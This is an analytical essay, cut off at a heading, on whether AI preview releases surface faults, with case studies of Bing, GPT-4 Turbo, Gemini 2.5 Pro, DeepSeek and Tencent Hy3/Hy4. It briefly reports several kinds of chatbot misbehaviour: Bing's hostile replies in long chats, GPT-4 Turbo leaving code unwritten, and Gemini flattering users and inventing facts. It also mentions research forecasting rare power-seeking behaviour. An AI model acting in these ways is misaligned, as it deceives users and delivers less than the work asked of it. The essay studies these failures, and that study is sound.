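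None of these studies measured the correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness across a large number of models. But even a very strong correlation would leave room for the gap that Epoch found. Suppose it is 0.9, and the usefulness of all models, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 20 points. The part of usefulness that the scores can't predict then has a standard deviation of:

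20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7 points

For two models with equal scores, the difference in usefulness has a standard deviation of 8.7 × √2, or about 12.3 points. A gap of 17 points or more would appear in about one such pair in six. The chance that the higher-scoring model is really more useful depends on how far apart the scores are:

| Gap in score, in standard deviations | Chance that the higher-scoring model is more useful |
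|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

A leaderboard can be a good guide for comparing this year's best model with one from two years ago, but nearly useless for choosing between first and second place. Most customers need the second comparison, because they have already ruled out the old model.

A high correlation between test scores and real results doesn't show that a model is good enough to use. Suppose the maintainers' acceptance rate were exactly 24 points below every model's test score. The correlation would be perfect, and the higher-scoring model would always be the better one. But a project that needed 60% of patches to be acceptable would be wrong to adopt a model that scored 70%, because only 46% of its patches would pass review. Finding the right cut-off requires measuring real work at least once, and the result may not hold for other kinds of work or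 newer models.

The medical trial shows that a cut-off can fail badly. All three models seemed good enough when they worked alone, at least at naming a relevant condition, but none helped people more than a search engine did. The ranking was also unreliable. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversations with people. The differences between the models in those conversations could be due to chance.

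### What a preview user would have to notice

Releasing a preview may not reveal this gap, because a preview usually lacks agreed answers to check the model's advice against. The researchers in the medical trial could measure the gap only because doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance. A real patient who was advised to lie down in a dark room would have had no reason to complain until much later, if at all. The developer could read the conversation, but if the patient had left out an important symptom, the model's reply might look reasonable.

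Experts are better able to notice faults. A maintainer previewing a coding model would probably see that its patches were verbose and might report it. Someone who can't read the code might keep the same patches because the program runs. Even many complaints wouldn't reveal a 24-point gap, because the model's developer wouldn't know how many bad patches users had accepted without comment.

Copilot Arena's users had another advantage over users of a single model's preview, since they could compare two suggestions for the same piece of code. A programmer who gets a mediocre suggestion from a preview will probably just keep typing. The researchers found the formatting errors in completions by running models on stored examples, so they didn't need live users to find that basic failure.

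None of these studies tested a preview release, since no developer collected complaints from the participants, fixed the model and measured it again. A proper test would need experts to list a model's faults independently. Researchers could then count how many of those faults the preview's users reported, and check which ones the developer had fixed by the official release.

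## How preview releases find faults, and the recorded cases

Without an experiment of that kind, the case for previews depends on an argument and a handful of incidents. The argument has five premises:

1. Users bring tasks that the developer didn't foresee.
2. There are enough users to run into rare faults.
3. Users notice the faults and report them.
4. The developer can trace each fault to its cause.
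5. The repair works and breaks nothing else.

A fault gets a good repair only if all five steps succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, only about a third of faults would get a good repair (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A preview in which only the early steps succeed can still be useful, because a developer that knows about a fault can at least warn people.

### How much a million replies can reveal

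Suppose a fault affects one reply in 1,000, and a preview produces a million replies. Users will see about 1,000 faulty replies. If they report one in every 200 of these, the developer will get about five reports. More generally, if a fault affects a share f of N replies and users report a share r of the faulty ones:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − f × r)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × f × r)

If users report one in every 200 instances of a fault, a preview with a million replies is no better at finding that fault than a test with 5,000 replies and a grader that catches every instance. For a fault that occurs in one reply per 100,000, either method has only about a 5% chance of finding it. Doubling the share of instances that users report would help the preview as much as doubling the number of replies.

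But this comparison assumes the fault is equally common in both places. If no test conversation goes beyond 20 messages, even a perfect grader will miss a fault that starts at message 30. The variety of users' tasks may therefore matter more than the number of users.

### How faults reach the developer

Written reports, such as forum posts, are the best way to find faults nobody has thought of. They may also include the steps that led to the fault, which helps the developer find the cause. Ratings take a single click, so more people give them, but a thumbs-down doesn't explain what went wrong.

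Usage logs don't depend on anyone noticing a fault. A developer can use them to see what people do with the model and to count malformed tool calls. But a log doesn't reveal that a plausible answer was false, and a developer may have promised not to use some of the data. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) states that, by default, OpenAI won't use data sent through its API to train or improve its models. (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

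Partner products help trace a fault and check the repair. The maker of a code editor, for example, can count failed tool calls automatically, then run the same jobs on the next version. However, a partner mostly reports faults that affect its own product.

In a live comparison, the developer randomly gives some users the old version and others the repaired one. This is the best check on whether a repair worked and what else it changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failed tool calls from 2% to 1.5%, the developer needs about 11,000 calls on each version, which a popular preview can supply quickly.

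Even a clear report can leave the cause uncertain. In *DeepSeek API usage reports extremely inflated token counts*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described raw tool-calling markers appearing in a DeepSeek model's answers. The user suspected that NVIDIA, the model's host, had failed to convert them, but the model might instead have written them incorrectly. DeepSeek may also never see a complaint posted on another company's forum.

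### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for preview users, described the main fault after the first week. In chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. Microsoft believed long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

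Some people used the chatbot for entertainment, which Microsoft said it hadn't fully envisioned, and a few chats lasted two hours. Microsoft later wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions, and that it had opened the preview to discover unusual uses like these.

Users' ratings showed little sign of the problem. In the same first week, 71% of the ratings for Bing's answers were positive. Microsoft found only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If 1% of the rated answers had come from chats that went badly wrong, and users had rejected them all, approval would have fallen only from 71% to about 70.3%.

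On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day. This prevented the long chats that caused the fault, but it didn't repair the model. Many users asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. They later reached 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft's posts didn't include figures for how often long chats still went wrong, so the higher limits are only indirect evidence of a repair.

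Microsoft had also missed an earlier warning. It had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user posted replies from it on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what people saw in the February preview.

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a user who posted that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The support representative didn't seem to understand and asked whether the post was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of web services, said in February that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

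Users in the Indian test therefore found the fault and described it in writing, but their reports didn't reach anyone who could act on them. In February the press reported the same kind of behaviour, including in a *New York Times* journalist's account of his conversations with the bot. Bing is good evidence that users find faults that internal tests miss, but weaker evidence that a quiet preview would have been enough to get the fault fixed.

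### GPT-4 Turbo's unfinished code

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo as a preview in November 2023. Users complained that it was "lazy" because, when asked to write code, it sometimes left part for them to complete, with a comment such as "implement method here". By late January, while the model was still a preview, over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo.

An existing benchmark had barely covered the fault. The makers of Aider, a program that uses language models to edit code, were testing models on 133 short exercises. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains that GPT-4 Turbo was usually lazy on only the two or three exercises with the most code. Even if laziness made the model fail all three, its score would drop by only about two points, less than the margin of error.

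Aider's makers therefore built a new test from large files in nine open-source projects. In each of its 89 tasks, the model must move a function out of the class that contains it. The grader checks that the moved function has about as many parts as the original, so a model that replaces most of the code with a comment fails.

The November preview passed 20% of these tasks in Aider's usual editing format. When Aider had the model write changes as a "unified diff", a standard way of listing added and removed lines, the score rose to 61% and tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to four. This change to the scaffold reduced the fault before OpenAI changed the model. Popular tricks, such as promising the model a $2,000 tip or telling it that the user had no hands, lowered the scores.

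On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a second preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said was meant to reduce laziness. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model scored lower than the November preview with unified diffs and higher with the older format, and concludes that it seemed lazier overall.

This is an unusually good outside check because the test existed before the repair, but its score reflects more than laziness. In the older format, the November model failed about 71 tasks, and lazy comments can explain at most 12 of those failures. In some others, the model may have left out code without a comment, but many failures probably came from badly formed edits. Aider says the score correlates well with other signs of laziness, but a lower score doesn't prove that the January model left more code unwritten, and OpenAI may have reduced the fault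 on other kinds of work.

The version meant for general use came out in April. According to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), it scored 34% on the laziness test, the worst of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a clear margin. The difference was small on the older short exercises, where it scored 62% against 63% to 66% for the other GPT-4 models, and Aider thought this was probably chance.

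The preview exposed the fault, but outsiders still found it in the official version after five months of complaints and one attempted repair. Aider kept the November preview as its default, which it could do because OpenAI still offered it. Once Aider's makers knew to use long files, they could reproduce the fault with 89 tasks, although it had taken millions of uses to expose it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missed tool calls

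Google released three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025 before the stable one. Developers complained that some of the March version's function calls (also known as tool calls) contained errors, and that the model sometimes didn't make a call when it should have.

In May, Google released a new preview to address this. Kilpatrick (2025), a product manager at Google, announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the model made fewer errors in function calls and had better "trigger rates", meaning how reliably it makes a call when needed. In a post quoted by TestingCatalog, Kilpatrick said that people had been reporting these problems.

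Google didn't give the error rate before or after the repair. The best outside evidence came from Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor. Maginative's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a Major Surprise Upgrade for Developers* quotes him as saying that Cursor had seen significantly fewer missed calls. Cursor was well placed to notice because its product makes so many calls, but it was also a partner praising a new release, and the statement included no figures.

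The announcement gave more prominence to the new preview's first place on WebDev Arena, a preference leaderboard for web applications. Voters judge the finished application, so they probably wouldn't notice a failed tool call that the model recovered from. The repair may still have improved the preview's ranking if fewer failed calls led to better applications.

Google automatically redirected requests for the March version to the May version. Customers got the repair without any work, but they could not return to the old version if the new one made their own product worse. Outsiders could also no longer run the two versions side by side. Aider could check OpenAI's repair only because both GPT-4 Turbo previews were still available.

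The June preview addressed complaints about style. Google said the model could now be more creative and give better-formatted answers. The model gained 24 points on Arena's main leaderboard, so voters liked it slightly more, but the score doesn't measure whether the people who had complained were satisfied.

One user complained about the final version in a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable release doesn't feel like a finished product*. The user had liked the March version and thought the June version sounded more natural, but said the June version's other faults carried over into the stable release. It ignored instructions, flattered the user and made things up, and after a few messages it stopped searching the web, the user wrote. The user had bought API access to go back to the earlier versions, but they were no longer available.

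This is one person's impression, without a controlled comparison, but the post shows a problem with relying on reports. The user hadn't worried about the June version's faults because "it was only a preview version" and something better would presumably replace it. Calling a model unfinished may discourage some of the complaints the developer hopes to collect.

### DeepSeek's stray characters

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025 as a full release, not a preview. Users found that it sometimes mixed Chinese into English text or added a stray character. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that the Chinese character 极 often appeared in file paths when the model edited code, and calls Cursor unusable. Readers can ignore a stray character in a sentence, but in a file path it makes a program look for a file that doesn't exist.

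On 22 September, 32 days after the release, DeepSeek replaced the model with V3.1-Terminus. In the documentation published with the model, DeepSeek says it reduced language mixing and "occasional abnormal characters", but in its announcement it promises "no more random chars" (DeepSeek, 2025). The weaker claim is easier to believe, because ruling out a rare fault takes many clean replies. The Cursor user also wrote that Terminus had fixed the problem, but was still waiting for Cursor to add it, so may have been repeating DeepSeek's announcement.

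None of the 12 benchmark scores that DeepSeek published for the two versions counts stray characters or mixed languages. Several hardly moved:

| Benchmark | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 30.0 | 38.5 |
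| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 49.2 | 45.0 |

DeepSeek had also changed the search agent's tools and prompt template, and either change could have affected the Chinese web research score, so the drop may not be due to the effort to keep Chinese out of English answers.

V3.1 was an official release, so users can find this kind of fault without a preview label. A preview might have let DeepSeek find the fault before customers started to rely on the model, but only if preview users had done similar work and reported what went wrong.

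A developer can sometimes find a basic failure without help from users. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, an update in May 2024 raised the share of valid JSON replies on an internal test from 78% to 85%. Adding regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns in text, raised it to 97%. The rules improved the result more than the new model did, and DeepSeek could measure both gains on its own test.

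### DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview on 24 April 2026, in a large version, Pro, and a small one, Flash. The German broadcaster DW explained that the preview would let the company use real-world feedback before finalising the model. The official Flash followed on 31 July, after 98 days, and the official Pro on 13 August, after 111 days.

Both models improved. DeepSeek kept Flash's design and size and repeated only the training stages after the base model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the official Flash overtook Pro on independent tests. NVIDIA lists Pro's scores on Humanity's Last Exam as 42.7 without tools and 60.0 with them, up from 37.7 and 48.2 in the preview.

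But DeepSeek doesn't connect these gains with anything its preview users reported. The change log and the launch announcement by DeepSeek (2026) describe better agents, adjustable reasoning effort and new prices, but don't mention any fault found in the preview. The company may have raised the scores by using complaints it didn't mention, or through training it would have done in those months anyway.

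DeepSeek did respond publicly to one request. It had planned to stop offering V4 Pro through its API after 14 September, but kept it available "in response to user demand". This was much easier than repairing a model, because users had said exactly what they wanted and DeepSeek already had the model.

Anthropic collects reports before release through a closed beta. Its *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a few companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 for several days before its February release. At bolt.new, which makes software for building apps, testers avoided sharing early impressions so they wouldn't influence each other. Harvey, a legal software company, ran its own benchmark and also asked experienced lawyers to try the model. These are good ways to get the expert, independent reports that an open preview usually lacks.

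Anthropic writes that the testers' feedback directly shaped the version it released, but its article describes many successes and no specific fault that a tester found and Anthropic fixed. One engineer at Shopify had no substantial feedback. A few days would also leave little time for retraining, though Anthropic could have changed settings or instructions.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

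Developers can also estimate how often a model will fail in wide use without waiting for users to encounter the failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method that estimates the probability that a query will produce the bad behaviour, which may be very small. An ordinary test records only whether the query produced it. When the behaviour is the production of an exact piece of text, a tester can calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each word or part of a word, even if the model never produces the text during the test.

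The researchers found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. If p is that highest probability and n is the number of queries, the pattern is approximately:

−log(−log p) = a + b × log n

The tester estimates a and b from the riskiest queries in a small sample, then calculates p for a much larger n. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The formula then gives:

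| Number of queries | Chance of the behaviour on the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the failure, but a million queries would have a real chance of triggering it at least once. Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of such rare failures could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They tried the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, so its accuracy for malformed tool calls or stray characters is unproven.

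The method can find a failure before any user suffers it. But the developer must know which behaviour to look for, and the sample must resemble what users will ask. Microsoft could not have forecast Bing's behaviour in two-hour chats from a sample of short ones. The method would suit DeepSeek's stray character better. After the first complaint, a developer could calculate the probability of that character at each point in a sample of coding tasks, estimate how common the fault would be in wide use, and repeat the calculation after the fix.

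### The cases against the premises

The developers disclosed much more about what users had reported than about causes or the success of repairs.

| Case | Did users bring unforeseen tasks? | Did it take many users? | Did users report the fault? | Did the developer explain the cause? | Did the repair work without new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, long chats | Yes | Unclear; a small number of earlier testers had reported similar replies | Yes, but Microsoft missed the earlier reports | Two likely causes | Limits reduced exposure but took away long chats |
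| GPT-4 Turbo, unfinished code | Unclear; short exercises mostly missed it | No, 89 suitable tasks were enough | Yes | No | Doubtful; Aider's results were mixed, then worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, tool calls | No evidence | Unclear | Yes | No | Probably improved, according to a partner |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, style | No evidence | Unclear | Yes, though one user dismissed faults in a preview | No | Voters preferred it, but at least one user found it worse |
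| DeepSeek V3.1, stray characters | No evidence | Unclear | Yes, after the official release | No | Reduced, according to DeepSeek, which gave no rates |
| DeepSeek V4 preview | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No specific fault disclosed | Not disclosed | Scores rose, with no link to users' reports |
| Claude Opus 4.6 closed beta | Not disclosed | No, only a few companies took part | Feedback given, but no specific fault disclosed | Not disclosed | No specific repair disclosed |

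## Tencent's Hy3 and Hy4: two previews and what changed after them

Tencent has disclosed more than the other developers about what changed after a preview. In 2026 it released two models as previews first, Hy3 and Hy4, and published error rates for the preview and official version of each. But it ran nearly all the tests itself, and both models got further training along with the repairs.

### Stepping away from the leaderboards

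Tencent released the Hy3 preview on 23 April, after rebuilding its training systems. In a company column that day, it wrote that it was moving away from public leaderboards because they are easily "gamed". It said it would instead judge its models by questions it wrote itself, the latest exams, human evaluation and trials in its products. In its English announcement, Tencent (2026) said more mildly that it prioritized "authentic evaluation beyond standard benchmarks".

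Shunyu Yao, who had argued for more realistic tests in *The Second Half*, was by then Tencent's chief AI scientist. ifanr's *实测腾讯 Hy3 正式版，这次终于赶上了AI 下半场* (2026) quotes him as saying that a main purpose of releasing a preview first is to get real-world feedback and fix problems that leaderboards can't reveal.

Tencent still published the base model's results on 20 public benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, on the preview's download page. The page also lists a score of 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI had stopped reporting two months earlier because of its faulty tasks.

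Publishing a benchmark score doesn't mean that Tencent trained for it, and one outside result is some evidence that it didn't. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the Hy3 preview's score fell the least of the four base models when questions the models could recite earned no credit. But that result can't show whether Tencent had trained the model on the same types of question.

One of the public scores also suggested a weakness. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the Hy3 base model got 26.5% right, compared with 34.4% for Moonshot's older Kimi K2. A model that knows fewer facts has more opportunities to invent them. But SimpleQA doesn't measure how often a model misreports a document it has just read, which was closer to the fault Tencent later fixed.

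### From the Hy3 preview to Hy3

Tencent had tried the preview in its own products before releasing it. It reported a success rate above 99.99% in its coding tool, CodeBuddy, and its office assistant, WorkBuddy, and no hallucinations in a trial of making slides.

Later figures make the earlier 99.99% success rate look much less impressive. According to ifeng Tech's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026), the share of tasks resolved in WorkBuddy and other products rose from 72% to 90% with the official Hy3, and the average time fell by 34%. If the 72% belongs to the preview, the 99.99% must have counted something much easier than finishing the user's task, perhaps requests that returned without a technical error.

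The official Hy3 came out on 6 July, 74 days after the preview. On its download page, Tencent writes that it gathered feedback from more than 50 products and used it to find and fix these faults:

- **Tool calls and formats.** Tencent fixed "multiple baseline reliability issues" and made the model better at recovering from failed calls.
- **Invented facts.** The hallucination rate fell from 12.5% to 5.4%.
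- **Common sense.** The error rate fell from 25.4% to 12.7%.
- **Long conversations.** The rate of problems in tests with several turns fell from 17.4% to 7.9%. The faults included losing track of what a word such as "it" referred to, and forgetting a restriction from an earlier message.

The tool-call repairs fit the idea that previews expose basic failures most closely, but Tencent doesn't report how often tool calls failed before or after the repairs. It reports that Hy3's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified varied by no more than 4% across scaffolds such as CodeBuddy, Cline and KiloCode. That figure is useful to customers who want to switch scaffolds, but it doesn't measure failed calls, and without the same figure for the preview, it doesn't show an improvement.

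Tencent is more specific about the hallucinations. Ziniu News's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布，Agent能力显著提升* (2026) reports that they appeared with long texts and AI search in Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot. Tencent cleaned the training data and trained the model to answer when it had evidence, say when it didn't, and avoid mixing up its sources. It then tested the model on material from usage logs. No other developer's case links a fault found in use so clearly to a repair and a measured result.

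Even after the fix, the hallucination rate is high for some uses. If 5.4% is the share of replies with a hallucination, and the errors are independent, someone who reads ten replies has a 43% chance of seeing at least one hallucination. With the preview, the chance would have been 74%.

It is also unclear how much the public preview contributed. Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy are Tencent's own products, so the company could have put an unreleased model into them and collected much of the same feedback. Outside developers also used the preview, and Tencent (2026) credits both them and its own businesses with helping to refine Hy3, but it doesn't name any fault that an outsider found first.

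Tencent also reports that the model's daily token use had grown twentyfold since the preview's launch. More use gives rare faults more chances to appear. The growth is weak evidence of quality, because Tencent was adding the model to more products and had offered it free on one outside platform for two weeks.

### The 270 experts

Tencent also had 270 experts judge Hy3 on tasks from their own work, without knowing which model had produced each answer. Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4, ahead of 2.51 for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hy3's lead was largest in front-end development, data and storage, and the automated testing and release of software.

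The experts were Tencent's own. The company's English page doesn't mention this, but ifeng Tech, citing Tencent's disclosure, and Zhong (2026), in *腾讯混元Hy3模型正式开源*, both call them internal experts. Tencent itself wrote that the judges for the later Hy4 preview were internal.

Blind judging stops staff from simply voting for their employer's model, but it doesn't make their work typical of work at other companies. Huang (2026) points out in *腾讯终于上桌了？* that Hy3 was strongest at finding information and using single tools, which office workers need every day, and suggests that this explains its success with Tencent's judges. On SWE-Bench Pro, Hy3 scored 57.9% and the newer GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%, though many of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

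The lead over GLM-5.1 is probably more than luck. If each expert judged one task, and the difference between the two models' marks had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average difference would be 1/√270, or 0.06 points. The lead of 0.16 points would be 2.6 times that. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lead would be only 1.8 times the standard error.

The published result compares Hy3 with a rival rather than with its earlier version, so none of this measures what changed after the preview. Adding the Hy3 preview as a third model in the same blind test would have given much better evidence of improvement.

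### From the Hy4 preview to Hy4

On 28 August, Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4, a new model with 770 billion parameters, compared with Hy3's 295 billion. Tencent listed two known faults: the model spent too long reasoning about complex tasks and tended to check its own work too much. The company also credited the early release of the Hy3 preview with making Hy3 "substantially better".

Tencent knew about both faults before it opened the preview, so the preview can't be credited with finding them. An accuracy score wouldn't reflect them, but testers can measure them without users by recording how long a model takes and how much text it produces.

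At the same time, Tencent published another blind test, in which 163 internal experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. The Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3. Tencent described its model as slightly ahead of both. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Rival | Hy4 preview won | Tied | Hy4 preview lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95 | 26 | 82 |
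| Kimi K3 | 104 | 16 | 83 |

A simple check is to leave out the ties and ask how often two equally good models would produce a gap this large. The number of standard errors between the result and an even split is:

(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

For GLM-5.3 this is 13/√177, or about 0.98. Two equal models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 37% of the time. For Kimi K3 the figure is 1.54, and equal models would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time. Both results are compatible with a tie. The Hy4 preview may still have been a little better, but the test was too small to establish it.

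Tencent also based training data on the everyday work of its own specialists in programming, games, finance and security, then asked internal experts to rate the model on engineering tasks. This is close to training for the test, because the judges' work influenced the training. It makes sense if Tencent mainly wants a model for its own staff, but other companies can't assume they would get the same benefit.

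Tencent launched the official Hy4 on 4 November, 68 days after the preview (Tencent, 2026). According to its announcement, the hallucination rate in internal tests fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%. Tencent also reported changes to how the model searches, aimed at finance and other office work and meant to help it find recent information, combine sources and check that facts agree.

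The faults Tencent had admitted in August were different. Its figures for Hy4's office, finance, game and research work don't include how long the model reasons or how often it rechecks an answer. Fixing one set of faults may also make the other worse, because a model that checks less will finish sooner but may let more false statements through. A useful report on the repair would give both the error rate and the time per task.

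For Hy4, Tencent recruited outside judges as well. Of the 213 finance professionals in a new blind test, 153 worked for other institutions, and about 70% of those 153 had more than five years' experience. The test covered 579 tasks, and Hy4 averaged 3.04, compared with 2.97 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.68 for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

If every model did every task, and the difference between two models' marks again had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be about 0.04 points. Hy4's lead of 0.36 points over Kimi and GLM would then be far too large to be luck, but its lead of 0.07 over DeepSeek would be only 1.7 standard errors. Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks derived from real financial work, so some of its lead may come from practice at this kind of job. That practice might be useful to a bank, but it is very little evidence of how well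 Hy4 would work for a hospital or a games studio.

The outside judges' scores don't include the Hy4 preview either. The nearest thing to an independent before-and-after comparison comes from Rabyte, a financial AI company that ran both the preview and Hy4 on its own investment-research benchmark. Hy4 scored 12.03 points higher. The benchmark is private, and Tencent announced the result.

### What the before-and-after figures can show

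Tencent doesn't give the number of cases behind its error rates. The last column shows roughly how many cases per version would put the fall in the error rate outside the usual 95% margin for chance, assuming Tencent tested each version on a separate random sample of equal size.

| Model | Error | Preview | Official | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | Hallucination | 12.5% | 5.4% | 120 |
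| Hy3 | Common sense | 25.4% | 12.7% | 70 |
| Hy3 | Several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% | 90 |
| Hy4 | Hallucination | 12.95% | 7.2% | 210 |
| Hy4 | Unsupported assumptions | 23.1% | 5.6% | 30 |

These are small numbers of cases for a company with usage logs from dozens of products, so luck is probably not the main worry. Running both versions on the same cases would usually reduce the number needed. The fall in Hy4's hallucination rate from 12.95% to 7.2% is the least certain result. A simple percentage can round to 12.95% only if there are at least 139 cases, so Tencent must have used at least that many, unless it weighted them. With exactly 139, the fall would be only 1.6 standard errors.

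How Tencent chose the cases could matter more than how many it had. Suppose a model invents something in 5% of its replies, at random. Testers pick 100 replies from its logs that users flagged as false and 700 that were fine, so the hallucination rate in this collection is 100/800, or 12.5%. They then send the same 800 requests to the unchanged model. It makes new random mistakes in about 5% of its replies, so the rate appears to fall by more than half.

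Real hallucinations aren't entirely random, since a confusing pair of documents will probably mislead the model again. The illusion also disappears if the testers run the old version again on all the requests instead of using its logged replies. Tencent may well have done that. Ziniu News reports only that the evaluation was based on real logs, which is consistent with either procedure.

Tencent may also have used the same user requests to repair the model and to test it. If a request exposed a hallucination, Tencent could have added a corrected answer to the training data and kept the request in the test. The model would then get that request right without necessarily doing better on new ones. Requests that users sent after Tencent had finished the repair would make a fairer test.

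The extra training is harder to separate from the repairs. Yang (2026), in *腾讯混元Hy3正式上线*, describes three changes to Hy3's later stages of training, namely more computing power, better and more varied data, and specific measures against the hallucinations that the preview had exposed. Public benchmark scores rose sharply over the same two months:

| Benchmark | Hy3 preview | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (agent tasks) | 29.1 | 55.3 |
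| MathArena Apex (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 38.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 46.0 | 57.9 |
| NL2Repo (building a whole code project) | 35.3 | 45.6 |

The mathematics score is the most informative because it tripled even though few users will have complained about the model failing the hardest competition problems. General training was therefore improving the model a great deal, and it could have reduced hallucinations and lost instructions even if no user had reported any.

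To separate the effects, Tencent could train a second version of Hy3 with the same extra computing power but without anything drawn from users' feedback. If that version had a hallucination rate of 8%, general training would account for 4.5 points of the fall from 12.5% to 5.4%, and the feedback for the other 2.6. Training a large model twice is expensive, but a developer could compare smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training.

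Hy4 is an even less clear case than Hy3, which at least kept the size and design of its preview. Between Hy4's preview and its official version, Tencent added the ability to understand images and operate a computer's graphical interface, and trained the model to use professional design software.

Hy3's hallucination rate ended at 5.4%, but the Hy4 preview's started at 12.95%, so either the problem came back or Tencent changed the test. The problem could have come back, because Tencent fixed it in Hy3's training and a new model doesn't automatically inherit those fixes. If it did, even the official Hy4, at 7.2%, would hallucinate more often than Hy3.

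A change of test seems more likely. The Hy3 figures come from a test based on Yuanbao's logs, while the Hy4 figures accompany a description of search for finance and office work. Harder questions would raise the rate for any model. If the test did change, the figures don't form a single trend and can't be used to tell whether Hy4 is better or worse than Hy3. Tencent could find out by running the official Hy3 on the Hy4 test.

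### Measurements from outside Tencent

The reviewer at ifanr asked both the Hy3 preview and the official version for a 3D model of the Golden Gate Bridge. The preview's bridge was rough and looked unfinished, while the official version produced several camera views and more realistic cars and reflections. This supports Tencent's claim of better front-end work, but it is a single example, and the reviewer knew which version was which. The comparison also didn't test for malformed tool calls or invented facts.

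The official Hy3 looks weaker in independent benchmark results. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) 与 Hy3 对比* lists Hy3 at 26 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3. On AA-Omniscience, which penalises false answers, Hy3's net score is −18, so its wrong answers outnumber its right ones by 18 for every 100 questions.

That result is consistent with Tencent's figures, because models answer difficult questions on AA-Omniscience without looking anything up, while Tencent's fixes were for long texts and search. But it shows that a hallucination rate of 5.4% on one company's test is a poor guide to how often a model makes things up elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out the Hy3 preview, which might have scored even worse.

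Hy3's results on Terminal-Bench also depend heavily on the benchmark's version. Huang reports 71.7% on version 2.1, but Artificial Analysis measured 1% on version 4.0, where GLM-5.3 scored 42%. The newer tasks are harder, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting, but a customer who had seen only the first score would have expected much better results. Hy3 costs about $0.07 per task on the index, compared with $2.01 for GLM-5.3, a difference that may matter more to someone with simple jobs.

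Outsiders can gather better evidence, because Tencent has published the trained parameters of the Hy3 preview, Hy3 and the Hy4 preview, and said at Hy4's launch that it would release Hy4's too. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a preview beside its successor, which customers couldn't do with the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after Google redirected requests for it. Tool calls would be a good place to start, since Tencent gave no error rates for them and software can check them against a schema. If 2% of the Hy3 preview's calls and 1% of Hy3's were invalid, a tester would need about 2,300 calls from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

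## When user feedback misleads, and how it becomes a test in turn

Tencent credits its preview's users with making Hy3 better, but feedback can also make a model worse. Users sometimes reward a fault, complain about something that isn't a fault, or miss a real one. Developers have responded partly by turning old conversations and complaints into tests, but they can overfit to those tests too.

### When users reward the fault

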